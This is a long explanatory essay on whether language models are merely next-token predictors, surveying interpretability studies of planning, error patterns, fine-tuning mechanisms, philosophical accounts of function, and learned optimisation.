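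All these predictions were better than chance for both base and fine-tuned models, but the probes for length and number of steps worked much better on the fine-tuned ones. Probes trained on one dataset kept some of their accuracy on a different one, for example when moved from one set of math problems to another. Within each model family, probes worked better on larger models, but they did not necessarily work better on a larger model from one family than on a smaller one from another.

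Dong and colleagues define any such success as response planning, a much weaker standard than Nainani and colleagues use. Because Dong's team always took the model's most probable token, the prompt completely determined the response. Every property of the response was therefore in some sense already implicit in the prompt, and the probes show only that some properties were easy to extract. A probe might predict the number of steps from the model's representation of the problem's difficulty, or the animal from its representation of the story's setting. The model could represent both without having planned the response.

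Comparing the probes with a predictor that sees only the prompt's text would help rule this out, but Dong and colleagues mainly compared them with random guessing. They also leave open whether the information affects the response.

The probes for the story animal and the correctness of an answer were less accurate in the middle of a response than near its beginning and end. Dong and colleagues suggest that a model starts with an outline, then concentrates on local details. But they trained these probes at the end of the prompt, so accuracy may also drop because the model stores the same information differently in the middle of the response. Models were also much worse than the probes at estimating the length of their own answers, so a model can contain information about its response without being able to report it.

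### Look-ahead in a chess network

Jenner and colleagues' study of Leela Chess Zero, a strong open-source chess program, gives a clearer example of look-ahead than most of the work on language. According to Nainani and colleagues' summary, Jenner and colleagues found representations of the best moves up to three plies ahead, which covers the program's own move, the opponent's reply and the program's next move. Other researchers found representations of a sequence of future moves in a network that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle.

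These networks were trained differently from language models, which have no outcome to influence during pretraining. Leela learns from games it plays against itself, and its training score depends partly on the result of each game. It also learns to match the moves that a search through possible continuations rates highly, so looking ahead directly improves its score.

The chess result therefore shows that a neural network can learn to look ahead within its own activations, but it does not show that next-token training leads to such lookahead. The result is more relevant to language models after reinforcement learning, which also rewards outcomes. Even in those models, planning a word or move is much narrower than having a learned objective.

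### Words a model is ready to say

In the rhyming study, the planned word usually appeared at the end of the line. Models can also represent words that they never write. In July 2026, Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which introduces a method called the Jacobian lens for finding such words. For an activation $h_{\ell,t}$ at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, the method measures how a small change would affect the final activations at the same position and at later positions $t'$:

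$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \quad t' \geq t$$

The researchers averaged this effect over positions and 1,000 prompts. Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ and then by the matrix that normally produces the output scores gives a ranking of the vocabulary. The top words are those the activation would tend to make the model say, now or later, across many contexts. The ranking does not predict what the model will say in the current text.

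When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it only counted. While it did so, the lens showed words such as "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer, along with "thoughts" and "consciousness". The top words switched to the next token only in the last few layers. In other examples, the lens showed that the model had noticed a bug in code or recognised a protein's function from its sequence. Most of this content described the task or an intermediate conclusion, not words the model was about to write.

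The lens can only express an activation as a list of single tokens, so it would return words whatever the activation represented. "Halfway" might be the nearest available label for a measure of progress that has little to do with the word. In roughly the first third of the model, the lists are mostly uninterpretable. Averaging over later positions does not seem to explain the findings, since the researchers got similar results when they measured only effects on the current position.

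Interventions give better evidence that the model uses this content. Only a few of the lens's word directions are strongly active at any one time. When the researchers suppressed this part of the activations, the model still wrote fluently and understood its input, but it struggled with more complex reasoning that it did not write out. The same representations therefore seem to support both what the model could say and some of its unwritten reasoning.

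The researchers compare this arrangement to global workspace theory, which holds that the brain makes a small part of its information available to many separate processes. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives the example of a person's deliberate plan about where to go shopping. In the full study, the researchers do not claim that language models share the brain's architecture, and they take no position on whether the comparison is relevant to subjective experience.

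One experiment tested whether training a model on words it might say changes its behaviour even when it never says them. The researchers trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour also improved when no one interrupted it, although they had not trained its behaviour in those situations. The lens now showed words such as "honest" and "integrity" there, and removing these representations largely reversed the improvement.

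## What errors and later training show about the objective

A training objective can affect a model's mistakes as well as its activations. If a model fails more often when the correct answer is unlikely text, learning to predict text probably still affects how it does other tasks. Comparing a model before and after post-training gives separate evidence, because both versions share the same pretraining.

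*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) borrows its approach from biology, where knowing what problem an animal had to solve helps predict its abilities. Clark's nutcracker, for example, buries thousands of seeds a year and does better on tests of spatial memory than the scrub jay, which relies much less on buried seeds. The researchers asked what habits a system would pick up from predicting internet text (autoregression is another name for next-token prediction), and looked for those habits in tasks where the probability of the text should not matter.

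### Answers that are improbable as text

One of these tasks was decoding a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "How" becomes "Ipx". Each coded message has exactly one correct solution, even when it is an odd sentence.

McCoy and colleagues used Bayes' rule to predict that models would nonetheless do better on ordinary sentences:

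$$P(\text{output} \mid \text{input}) \propto P(\text{input} \mid \text{output})\, P(\text{output})$$

The first factor on the right measures how well the coded message fits a proposed solution, and the second measures how probable that solution is as text. If a model's estimate of the first factor were exact, it would be zero for every wrong solution, and the second factor would make no difference. If the estimate is imperfect, wrong solutions get some weight, and more probable text has an advantage. Suppose a model's estimate of the first factor is 0.9 for the correct word "owl" and 0.05 for "own", but "own" is a thousand times more probable after "a bridge of their". The odds are then about 56 to 1 in favour of "own".

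The researchers tested this on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with a shift of 13. They took 100 sentences from a news site, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" They replaced some of the words to make a less probable set, with sentences like "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?", then shuffled the words of these sentences to make the least probable set. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the original sentences correctly but only 13% of the shuffled ones.

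Another test used news sentences with single words changed, to see which mistakes the models would make. When the correct solution ended in "a bridge of their owl", GPT-4 wrote "own". Both models restored the more plausible word more often than they gave the correct one.

The effect also appeared in tasks other than ciphers. GPT-4 reversed a list of words correctly 97% of the time when the result was an ordinary sentence and 53% when it was an improbable one. In another task, GPT-4 had to swap every "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it. Its accuracy was 83% when the result was an ordinary sentence and 2% when the result was a jumble.

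### Rare tasks and rare numbers

How common a task is in text also matters. McCoy and colleagues compared familiar tasks with rarer versions that are about equally complex:

| Common version | GPT-4 accuracy | Rarer version | GPT-4 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift of 1 | 82% | Decode a shift of 2 | 2% |
| Join the first letters of words | 76% | Join the second letters | 3% |
| Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 | 33% | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 0% |
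| Sort words alphabetically | 80% | Sort them in reverse | 32% |

Worked examples of the formula with 9/5 are common because it converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. On shift ciphers, GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, which are the most common in web text, and fewer than 3% of the messages with any other shift. The size of the shift cannot explain this, because GPT-4 did much worse with a shift of 2 than with a shift of 3.

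Sorting numbers served as a check. Alphabetical order appears in web text about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, but ascending and descending order appear about equally often. GPT-4's accuracy was also about equal for ascending and descending order, at 82% and 80%.

To test counting, the researchers gave the models lists of 1 to 100 letters or words. GPT-4's accuracy correlated more strongly with how often the correct number appears in web text (rank correlations of 0.84 for words and 0.88 for letters) than with the number's size (0.70 and 0.76). The researchers then tested the models on numbers at least twice as common as their neighbours, and on those neighbours. The two groups had the same average size, but the models did much better on the common numbers. For example, GPT-4 correctly counted a list of 30 letters but also answered 30 for a list of 29.

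A model that keeps an approximate count would make this kind of mistake if it favoured numbers that people write often when it was unsure of the exact one. Claude 3.5 Haiku's character count is approximate, but McCoy and colleagues did not look inside GPT-4, so they could not tell whether it had an internal count.

### Reasoning models

The figures for GPT-4 are now mainly of historical interest. Even in 2023, the models decoded shift ciphers more accurately when they could write out intermediate steps, though they still did better on common shifts and probable sentences. In 2024, OpenAI released o1, which it had trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering.

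In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on a preview version of o1. It did much better than the earlier models, especially on rare tasks. For instance, it joined the second letters of words with 99.9% accuracy, compared with 3% for GPT-4. But its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable.

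o1 was so accurate on most rare tasks that McCoy and colleagues needed other ways to detect any remaining difficulty. When they made sorting harder by using only words that begin with "i", o1 did better at alphabetical order than at reverse order. They also counted the tokens o1 produced before answering. It used far more to join the second letters of words than the first letters, although it was almost always right in both cases.

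Two later studies suggest that the pattern persisted after o1. *CipherBank* (2025) tested models including DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, and found that they generally decoded text with familiar patterns better than less structured text. The researchers attribute this to models fitting their partial solutions to plausible language instead of strictly applying the cipher's rule. This comparison is less controlled than the ones in *Embers of Autoregression*, because the two types of text may differ in more than their probability. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) describes a method for generating better task instructions. On shift ciphers, these instructions helped most with the less common shifts, possibly because they explained what to do when a letter passes the end of the alphabet. Some of the models' trouble with rare shifts therefore came from difficulty applying a method that they could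 follow when given better instructions.

There seem to be no published tests of this kind on the strongest models of 2026. Improbable answers may still be harder for those models, but their failure rates may differ from those measured in 2023 or 2024.

### What the errors show

These errors are good evidence that training on text affects how models do other tasks, but not that the models lack internal structure. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) classes the argument from Bayes' rule as an analysis at the "computational level", which describes the problem a system solves without specifying the steps it takes. McCoy and colleagues likewise do not claim that a model calculates the two factors separately. A network could track letters, counts and word meanings in detail and still favour common text whenever its calculation left the answer uncertain.

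The errors are evidence against the idea that GPT-4 had learned a single exact procedure for all shift ciphers, because it would then have handled a shift of 2 about as well as a shift of 3. Its knowledge seems to have been specific to particular shifts, much as Othello-GPT appears to use separate rules for different parts of the board.

Models' errors on rare tasks are weaker evidence about the next-token objective than about the training data. McCoy and colleagues point out that most kinds of neural networks do better on tasks with more training examples. A network trained on the same text with a different loss would therefore probably also do worse on rare tasks. The preference for probable answers is more specific to the objective, because we would expect it from a system that has learned how probable different texts are.

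Human performance also depends on frequency. In an experiment that McCoy and colleagues cite, people who read "The mother gave the candle the daughter" often took it to mean that the daughter received the candle. McCoy and colleagues think people decoding a cipher might well likewise write "own" for "owl". People also do better on tasks they have practised than on similar new ones. Since people show these effects too, the effects alone don't prove that a system only predicts text.

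McCoy and colleagues expect people to be less affected than models, because a person who can decode one shift can usually apply the same method to another. This is plausible, but they did not give people the same tasks, so the size of the difference is unknown.

McCoy and colleagues claimed only that some cases of counting words or reversing lists are harder for language models than others. GPT-4 reversed nearly all the lists that formed ordinary sentences when reversed. *Are AI language models scientific models of language?*, by the philosophers Ladyman and Nefdt, overstates this claim by taking it to mean that predicting each token from earlier ones prevents models from doing either task.

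### What later training scores

o1's remaining errors raise the question of how much a new scoring rule changes a model. Supervised fine-tuning keeps the next-token loss and changes only the examples. Reinforcement learning differs more, because the whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ receives a reward $r(x, y)$.

When a program checks the answers, the reward might simply be 1 or 0. When people compare answers instead, a second model usually has to estimate the reward from their choices. A common formula for the probability that people prefer answer $a$ to answer $b$ is

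$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a) - r(b))}}$$

Training then adjusts the weights $\theta$ to raise the average reward. In the simplest method, the adjustment follows

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y) \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

The objective is still a sum over single tokens, as in pretraining, but the tokens now come from the model's own answer, and the reward determines how strongly training reinforces them.

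Training a model on a reward instead of the next-token loss can change which behaviour scores best. Suppose that 70% of the documents that answer a certain question get it wrong in the same way and 30% get it right. The best model under the next-token loss gives the wrong answer a probability of 0.7, while the best model under a reward for correct answers alone always gives the right one. *A Tutorial on LLM Reasoning* (2025) draws a similar contrast, suggesting that o1's training probably relied on maximising reward and not only on reducing prediction errors.

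In practice, developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the model's earlier probabilities $p_{\text{ref}}$. If $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, the best possible result is

$$p^*(y \mid x) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 0.5$, a correct answer's weight rises by a factor of about 7.4, which in the example raises the right answer's probability from 30% to 76%. A right answer that started at 3% would reach only 19%. This training can therefore make a model much more accurate, but the model remains more likely to give right answers that were already probable before the training.

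OpenAI has not published enough detail to show whether this explains o1's errors. McCoy and colleagues suggest two other possible explanations. The model may be biased toward probable text as it writes its reasoning, or toward lines of reasoning that lead to plausible-looking answers.

Some researchers think that token-by-token output limits what any of this training can achieve. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) stresses that a model writes text by applying the same function for each new token, and argues that "reasoning" describes the form of the output and not the logic of the system. But repeated application only describes how the output is produced, not what the function computes each time. On the prompt about Dallas, Haiku computed "Texas" as an intermediate step toward "Austin" within a single prediction.

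### New mechanisms or stronger ones

If post-training built entirely new mechanisms, the structures inside a finished model would reveal little about pretraining. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) examines whether it does, using a task that requires keeping track of objects. Each prompt lists the contents of seven boxes, with statements such as "The apple is in box F", and ends with "Box F contains the". The researchers compared Llama-7B with three versions of it that they or other developers had trained further.

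They first looked for the attention heads that Llama-7B uses for the task by replacing the signals passing between heads with signals from altered prompts. They kept the 72 heads whose replacement did the most damage. They then tested these heads in all four models by replacing each remaining head's output with its average, leaving the MLPs unchanged. Guessing among the seven objects would be right 14% of the time.

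| Model | Further training | Accuracy of whole model | Accuracy with only the 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations with users | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, through a small set of added weights | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, without such added weights | 82% | 72% |

Random sets of the same number of heads got almost nothing right. The original 72 heads also outperformed all of Llama-7B when they were used in the arithmetic models, so further training must have improved either those heads or the information that reached them.

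The heads had the same functions in every model. Some find the position of the right object in the list, others pass this position on, and a final group uses it to retrieve the object. Prakash and colleagues tested this by copying activations between prompts. In one example, the correct answer was the first of three objects, a document. They inserted position signals from another prompt whose answer was the third object, a computer. If the heads carry positions, the model should then name the third object in the original list, a cross, and it usually did.

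Prakash and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning improves existing mechanisms instead of replacing them. This fits their results, but fine-tuning also added heads to the circuit. When they repeated the search in the two arithmetic models, they found circuits of 175 heads, which included all or nearly all of the original 72. The extra heads do the same jobs as the old ones, so whether they count as a new mechanism is partly a matter of definition.

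In another experiment, the researchers copied the output of selected heads from the arithmetic models into Llama-7B. Copying the heads that fetch the object raised Llama-7B to the accuracy of the better models. This shows that the models still encode objects in compatible ways, but it is weaker evidence of where the improvement began, because the output of those heads already contains the answer. Copying the heads that pass on the position also raised accuracy considerably, which is better evidence that further training had improved an earlier step.

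Todd and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on questions such as "What month is four months after June?" Before fine-tuning, the model was always right when the month's number plus the number of months to add was 12 or less, but its accuracy on the full test, which went up to 95 months, was 36.3%. Fine-tuning on sums of up to 24 raised this to 71.9%.

The model's number circles were clearer after fine-tuning. For periods linked to base 10, such as 2, 5 and 10, the $R^2$ of the fit to perfect circles rose by an average of 0.23, compared with about 0.04 for other periods. Fine-tuning therefore strengthened the structure the model already used for addition.

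The clearer circles explain only a small part of the improvement, however. When Todd and colleagues copied the circles for the month and the added number into the original model, its accuracy rose only from 36.3% to 37.3%. They recovered most of the gain by copying the 16 directions in which the two models differed most. Fine-tuning must therefore have changed much that lies outside the circles, in parts of the activations that nobody has yet interpreted.

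Their results also connect the models' internal structure with the pattern of errors that McCoy and colleagues found. The original Llama made most of its mistakes on large numbers of months and, in a separate test, on long lines of text. Todd and colleagues point out that both are probably rare in training data, so the model may represent them less accurately.

Most of this evidence concerns new data more than a new objective. Todd and colleagues' ordinary fine-tuning applied the usual next-token loss to the correct month, and the models that Prakash and colleagues studied also learned from example texts. Neither study tested reinforcement learning from preferences or from checked answers. The comparison of base and instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B comes closer to the post-training of a commercial chatbot. The base model planned less accurately, but the comparison covered only two dozen coding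 tasks in one small model.

### Findings that need a base model

Several of the most detailed findings about internal structure come from Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had already been through post-training when it was studied. A structure found only in Haiku might have come from pretraining, later training or both, so it cannot by itself show what next-token prediction produces. Because Haiku is a closed model, outsiders cannot compare its versions from before and after post-training to find out. Ladyman and Nefdt also note that companies keep most details of their fine-tuning secret.

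*Embers of Autoregression* has the same weakness, because it tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 after post-training and did not test their base models. McCoy and colleagues attributed the errors to next-word prediction partly because that stage of training is much longer than post-training, which they left for later work.

Researchers can avoid the effects of fine-tuning by studying base models. *Production and Perception in LLMs* (2026), a study of how models respond to poems, used the base version of Llama-3.1-8B to avoid the "helpful assistant" effect of fine-tuning. Evidence from the same base model shows that the character count used to place line breaks does not depend on post-training.

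The evidence is at least as strong for numbers. Periodic number representations appear in models that had only pretraining, including GPT-J, base Llama-3.1-8B and the transformers that Fu and colleagues trained from scratch. These results make it likely that next-token training can produce something like Haiku's separate paths for size and last digit, though they don't prove that Haiku's paths came from pretraining.

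It is less certain that pretraining alone produces planning. Base Gemma-2-2B plans some tokens of code, but the clearest evidence that a model chooses a rhyme in advance and writes towards it still comes from Claude Haiku, which is not a base model. Showing that pretraining alone produces this behaviour would require the same experiments on a base model that writes rhyming couplets equally well.

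## Whether internal structure shows what a model is optimised for

People who reject the description "next-token predictor" often point to structures like the character counter. Their reasoning has roughly this form:

1. Pretraining scored the network only on the probability it gave to the next token.
2. The trained network contains a structure that computes something else, such as the number of characters in a line.
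3. Therefore, the network is optimised for more than predicting the next token.

Both premises are true of the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, which uses a character count and has had no post-training. But the conclusion follows only with a further premise connecting what a network computes to what it is optimised for. Whether any such premise is plausible depends on what "optimised for" means.

"Optimised for" may refer to the score that training improved. In that sense, a base model is optimised only for predicting the next token, and finding a counter inside the network does not change the loss it was trained on. The phrase may also describe what a part is for, as when people say that the heart is for pumping blood, or it may mean that the network itself has a goal and works towards it.

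### What the counter is for

Many philosophers define a body part's function by its history. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) explains that the heart's function is to pump blood because natural selection favoured hearts for that effect. Hearts also make a thumping sound, but this is not their function, because the sound did not help animals survive.

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, apply the same idea to language models. They hold that the function of a particular set of weights is determined by its role in lowering the loss during training. By this standard, the counter is for counting characters, and training kept it because counting improved prediction. Likewise, the heart is for pumping blood, and evolution kept it because pumping blood helped animals survive and reproduce. The heart's function does not mean that natural selection favoured it for anything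 beyond survival and reproduction. Similarly, the counter is optimised for counting, but this does not make the network optimised for more than prediction.

There is good but indirect evidence that training kept the count because it helps predict line breaks. Removing the count from a finished model raises the loss mainly where a line break is due. This shows what the count contributes now, and only indirectly why training kept it. To test the reason directly, researchers could train matching networks on text with and without fixed-width lines, and see whether only the networks trained on fixed-width lines learn to count.

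Looking inside a network cannot establish selected function, because selected function depends on history. *Making AI Intelligible* discusses the awkward result that a creature without an evolutionary past would have no selected functions. If a random-number generator happened to produce exactly the weights of Llama-3.1-8B, the resulting network would count characters just as well, but its counter would have no selected function because training did not produce it.

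A part's history may also fail to settle exactly what the part is for. Toads snap at small, dark, moving objects, and this helped their ancestors catch flies. The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that if all such objects in a toad's surroundings were flies, evolution would favour a detector of flies and a detector of small dark things equally. The same problem arises when "@@" disrupts Claude 3.5 Haiku's character counter in ordinary prose. The counter is malfunctioning if it is for counting characters since the last line break, but working normally on unusual text if it is for counting from whatever usually starts a line. Since "@@" is presumably rare in prose, the training loss would have been nearly the same either way.

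### Training compared with natural selection

In a simple model of natural selection, a variant $i$ that makes up a share $p_i$ of a population has the following share in the next generation:

$$p_i' = p_i\,\frac{f_i}{\bar f}$$

Here $f_i$ is the variant's average number of offspring and $\bar f$ is the population's average. A variant with a 10% share and 1.2 times the average number of offspring rises to 12%. The formula only describes how the shares of existing variants change, and new variants have to come from random mutation.

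Unlike natural selection, training usually adjusts a single network, which has no offspring and does not compete with other networks. The training algorithm also calculates which way to change each weight, whereas mutations are random. Goldstein and Levinstein call this the crucial difference but do not think it matters for function. They seem right, because in both cases a part's useful effect explains why the part is there. They also write that both processes create "a clear sense of a goal", but that goal is only a way of describing the process, and the resulting animal or network need not have the same goal.

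In one respect, a part's function should be easier to trace in a network than in an animal. Natural selection acts on whole organisms, so a useless gene can spread because it lies next to a useful one on a chromosome. Training calculates a separate adjustment for every weight, and researchers who save these adjustments can check how each one affected the loss.

Both processes also produce by-products. Even in an untrained Othello network, probes could read the board more accurately than if they had always guessed "empty". Training had not selected that information, so finding a quantity in the activations does not show that it has a function.

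Philosophers disagree about whether pretraining can give a network functions that concern the world outside the text. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) discusses the view of Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière, who doubt that predicting missing words is enough. They think later training may be enough, because it can push a model to make its answers match the facts. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that tracking the world can be a means of prediction, since a model that represents some physics will predict a physics textbook better. The example of the heart supports their reply insofar as it shows that a part can have the function of doing something that is only a means to something else. The character counter does not settle the dispute, because line length is a property of the text itself.

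### Play-Doh and WD-40

Grzankowski and colleagues give two arguments that language models are more than next-token predictors. One is that a thing's function can change, though a new use changes it only if people also redevelop the thing for that use. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner, but children played with it, and it became a toy when the manufacturer developed it as one, adding colours and moulds. The company behind WD-40 designed it to displace water from machine parts. Many people use it as a lubricant, but the company has hardly changed the basic product to suit them, so Grzankowski and colleagues conclude that it is still just a water displacer.

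They first apply this to the claim that language models are "just number crunchers". Training adjusts the arithmetic to predict tokens, so the models are at least token predictors. By the same reasoning, they become more than token predictors when developers train them further to answer questions, give advice and make jokes.

The argument is plausible for chatbots, but it depends on post-training. Users can get answers from a base model with a well-chosen prompt, but nobody has adjusted it for that purpose. The argument does not depend on what is inside the network. If a chatbot looked up its answers in an enormous table, and developers revised the table to please users, its function would change in the same way.

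Conversely, a network's function can change while its mechanisms stay largely the same. In the box-tracking experiments, further training mostly strengthened attention heads that the base model already used. Someone comparing those heads without knowing how each network was trained could not have told which model was for chatting and which was for arithmetic.

### What "next-token predictor" fails to explain

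Grzankowski and colleagues also argue that the description loses important explanations. They compare it with the gene's-eye view of evolution, popularised by Richard Dawkins, which treats genes as the only units of selection. They argue that this view is too narrow because genes have to work together. Some genes spread by making extra copies of themselves even though this disrupts the rest of the genome. Biologists have to consider selection on the whole genome as well as on the gene to explain such cases. The philosopher David Hull therefore distinguished replicators, which are copied, from interactors such as organisms, whose interactions with their environment determine which replicators get copied.

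Grzankowski and colleagues argue that although a model produces text one token at a time, this does not explain the structure of its sentences and paragraphs. They imagine one model trained to answer questions about baseball and another trained to give baking advice. Both predict tokens, so token prediction alone cannot explain why the first can answer questions about pitchers but not about whisking eggs.

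This example is weak because a defender of the reductive description can add that the two models learned from different texts. The effect of "@@" on line breaks is a better example. Researchers predicted that error from the mechanism, and could not have predicted it from knowing only that Haiku predicts tokens, or even from knowing what texts it learned from.

The biological comparison also has weaknesses. Grzankowski and colleagues describe pretraining as reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a response at random and becomes more likely to repeat it if it succeeds, but pretraining involves no such trial and error. They also cite the wide reach of attention as a sign that a model has learned the structure of sentences, but an untrained transformer can attend just as widely. The features and circuits that researchers have since traced are much better evidence.

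With better examples, the argument does show that "next-token predictor" is an incomplete explanation of a model, which is a good reply to the suggestion that prediction is all there is to say about it. But this does not show that the model had a second training objective, just as studying whole organisms does not show that evolution favoured something other than reproductive success.

### The objective and the mechanism

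Scott Alexander makes a related argument in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026). Kelsey Piper's article for The Argument, *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, had criticised the slogan that language models just predict the next token, and contrasted base models with models trained to follow instructions. Some readers objected that later training only adds to a machine that still basically predicts tokens. Without relying on post-training, Alexander replies that this objection confuses the process that shaped a system with what the system does.

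Alexander's main comparison is with people doing mathematics. Evolution shaped the human brain for survival and reproduction, but someone solving an equation is not thinking about either. He adds that the brain learns largely by predicting its sensory input, much as a model learns by predicting tokens. In both cases, he argues, this learning produces knowledge of the world and ways of reasoning, which run on strange low-level mechanisms. His examples of these mechanisms are Haiku's curved representation of character counts and a torus-shaped pattern in the activity of brain cells that track location.

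The argument builds on an older post by Yudkowsky, *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007), which takes its title from a remark by the psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides. Human taste buds evolved when sugar and fat were scarce, and they still make people want both today, when eating too much of either is harmful. A person deliberately trying to spread their genes would avoid most cookies, but people instead act on preferences that used to help their ancestors reproduce.

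Yudkowsky distinguishes a thing's cause, shape, consequences and meaning to users, and points out that only the shape is in the thing itself. For the counter, the cause is training on text with fixed-width lines, and the shape is a set of attention heads and a curve in the activations. The consequences are usually better predictions, and sometimes mistakes near "@@". Interpretability research examines the shape and some of the consequences. Inferring an additional objective from the shape assumes that a structure's purpose is part of its shape.

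Systems that calculate the thing they maximise differ from systems that do not. The chess program Deep Blue calculated the value of positions and chose moves accordingly, whereas taste buds respond to a cookie without calculating how eating it will affect the number of descendants. This difference remains even though, in evolutionary explanation, executing adaptations can fairly be described as the way organisms maximise fitness.

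Alexander presents the theory that the brain learns mainly by prediction with more confidence than his argument needs, since his distinction between objective and mechanism holds even if the theory is wrong. His claim that reasoning looks like "good, normal thinking" in both humans and AI is harder to defend. He gives carrying the one as an example of ordinary mathematical thinking. Haiku's explanation of its arithmetic also described carrying the one, but its attribution graph showed a different method. Alexander's distinction leaves open whether the mechanism resembles human thought.

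### The best reductive reply

Someone who holds that language models only predict the next token can accept every mechanism researchers have found. Pretraining changes the weights only in response to errors in prediction, so it strengthens a structure only if doing so improves prediction. Every known use of Haiku's character count helps the model predict a token. On this view, counting is part of how the model predicts rather than an additional task.

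Some critics of the slogan say much the same. Beckmann and Queloz argue that models develop something like understanding, but that a model learns to tell the Golden Gate Bridge from the Brooklyn Bridge only if this helps it predict text. If a distinction never helps with prediction, they write, "the model will never learn" it. Alexander similarly grants that all human faculties can be explained by their effects on survival and reproduction. Both statements are slightly too strong, because training and evolution also produce by-products, but a by-product is not evidence of a second objective.

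This reply defeats the inference from internal structure to an additional objective, but it does not show that prediction fully describes what the network does. Beckmann and Queloz point out that we can learn little from the training task about how a network carries it out, and they cite grokking as an example. Some networks first memorise their training examples and do badly on new ones. Much later in training, they suddenly do well on new examples too, while measures of their internal complexity fall. In the modular addition experiments of Nanda, Chan and colleagues, the network already answered all its training examples correctly while it was memorising them. The task and the accuracy on those examples were the same before and after the change, so only the mechanism explains why the network could later add pairs of numbers it had not seen.

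Lin similarly accepts that models are next-token predictors at the level of mechanism, and objects only when people treat this as a complete account. He also warns against the opposite mistake of inferring beliefs, desires or intentions from good performance. He suggests using these words only for carefully specified roles that a system can be shown to fill.

A reductive view can also rest on a specific claim about the network's internals. Klein (2025), in *What Do Language Models Model?*, rejects the argument that a system cannot have some ability because its operations are "merely" statistics or token prediction. By that reasoning, computers could not do linear algebra, because they contain only logic gates. Klein argues instead that human language depends on representations with more structure than an ordered list, such as a graph, and that a transformer's residual stream supports only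 list-like ones. He concludes that language models model a body of text, not the human abilities that produced it.

This claim is more informative than the slogan because evidence about networks could refute it. But Klein takes the premise about human thought largely from earlier cognitive science, limits the argument to simple transformers, and describes the paper as a draft he is not entirely happy with. His conclusion also concerns whether models work as people do, and a network could have goals or lack them whether or not its methods resemble human ones.

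### Learned objectives

The remaining sense of "optimised for" requires the network to have a goal of its own. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) gives the usual definition of an optimiser, which is a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. Training is an optimiser because it searches for weights with a low loss. If the trained network is also an optimiser, it is called a mesa-optimiser, and its learned objective may differ from the training loss.

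Deep Blue fits the definition of an optimiser, although programmers supplied its objective. *Willpower, Human and Machine*, another of Alexander's posts, uses animals to illustrate learned optimisers. Evolution gave some organisms fixed behaviours, such as growing towards light. It gave others drives, such as hunger, which they find their own ways to satisfy. A hungry person can work out how to open a fridge and get some cheese, although none of their ancestors evolved that behaviour.

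The character counter is more like a plant growing towards light than a thermostat. A thermostat compares a current value with a target and acts to close the gap. The counter tracks how much room is left on the line but doesn't act to fill it, and researchers have not found it scoring possible lines to compare them. Haiku's planned rhymes are closer to the thermostat, because the model writes towards a chosen word, but that target lasts for only one line.

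### Learning from examples in a prompt

The clearest proposal for how a transformer could contain an optimiser concerns in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from examples in its prompt while its weights stay fixed. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (von Oswald et al., 2022) claims that a transformer can do this by running a version of its own training algorithm on the examples.

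Suppose a prompt gives pairs of numbers $(x_i, y_i)$ and asks for the $y$ that belongs to a new $x$. One way to answer is to fit a line $y = wx$ by reducing the error

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i (w x_i - y_i)^2$$

Starting from $w = 0$, a single step of gradient descent with step size $\eta$ gives $w = \eta \sum_i y_i x_i$. The prediction for the new $x$ is then

$$wx = \eta \sum_i y_i\,(x_i\,x)$$

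This is a sum of the known answers, each weighted by how well its $x_i$ matches the new $x$. Attention has the same form if the $x_i$ are the keys, the $y_i$ are the values, the new $x$ is the query, and the layer omits the softmax. A simplified attention layer can therefore produce exactly the same answer as one step of gradient descent.

For the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), the best value of $w$ is 2. With $\eta = 0.1$, the first step gives $w = 1$, and the next two give 1.5 and 1.75. Each layer in a stack could perform one step. *Context Collapse* (2026), which reviews this research, reports a proof that the best possible transformer in one such setting performs a single step of a refined form of gradient descent.

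This evidence may not apply to language models, because it comes from networks trained on random linear regression problems. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) describes this setting and also distinguishes between showing that a transformer could implement an algorithm and showing that training would find the necessary weights. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023) examines models with ordinary pretraining. One check is to change the order of the examples in a prompt. Gradient descent on all the examples at once gives the same result in any order, so a model whose answers depend on the order must be doing something else, at least in part.

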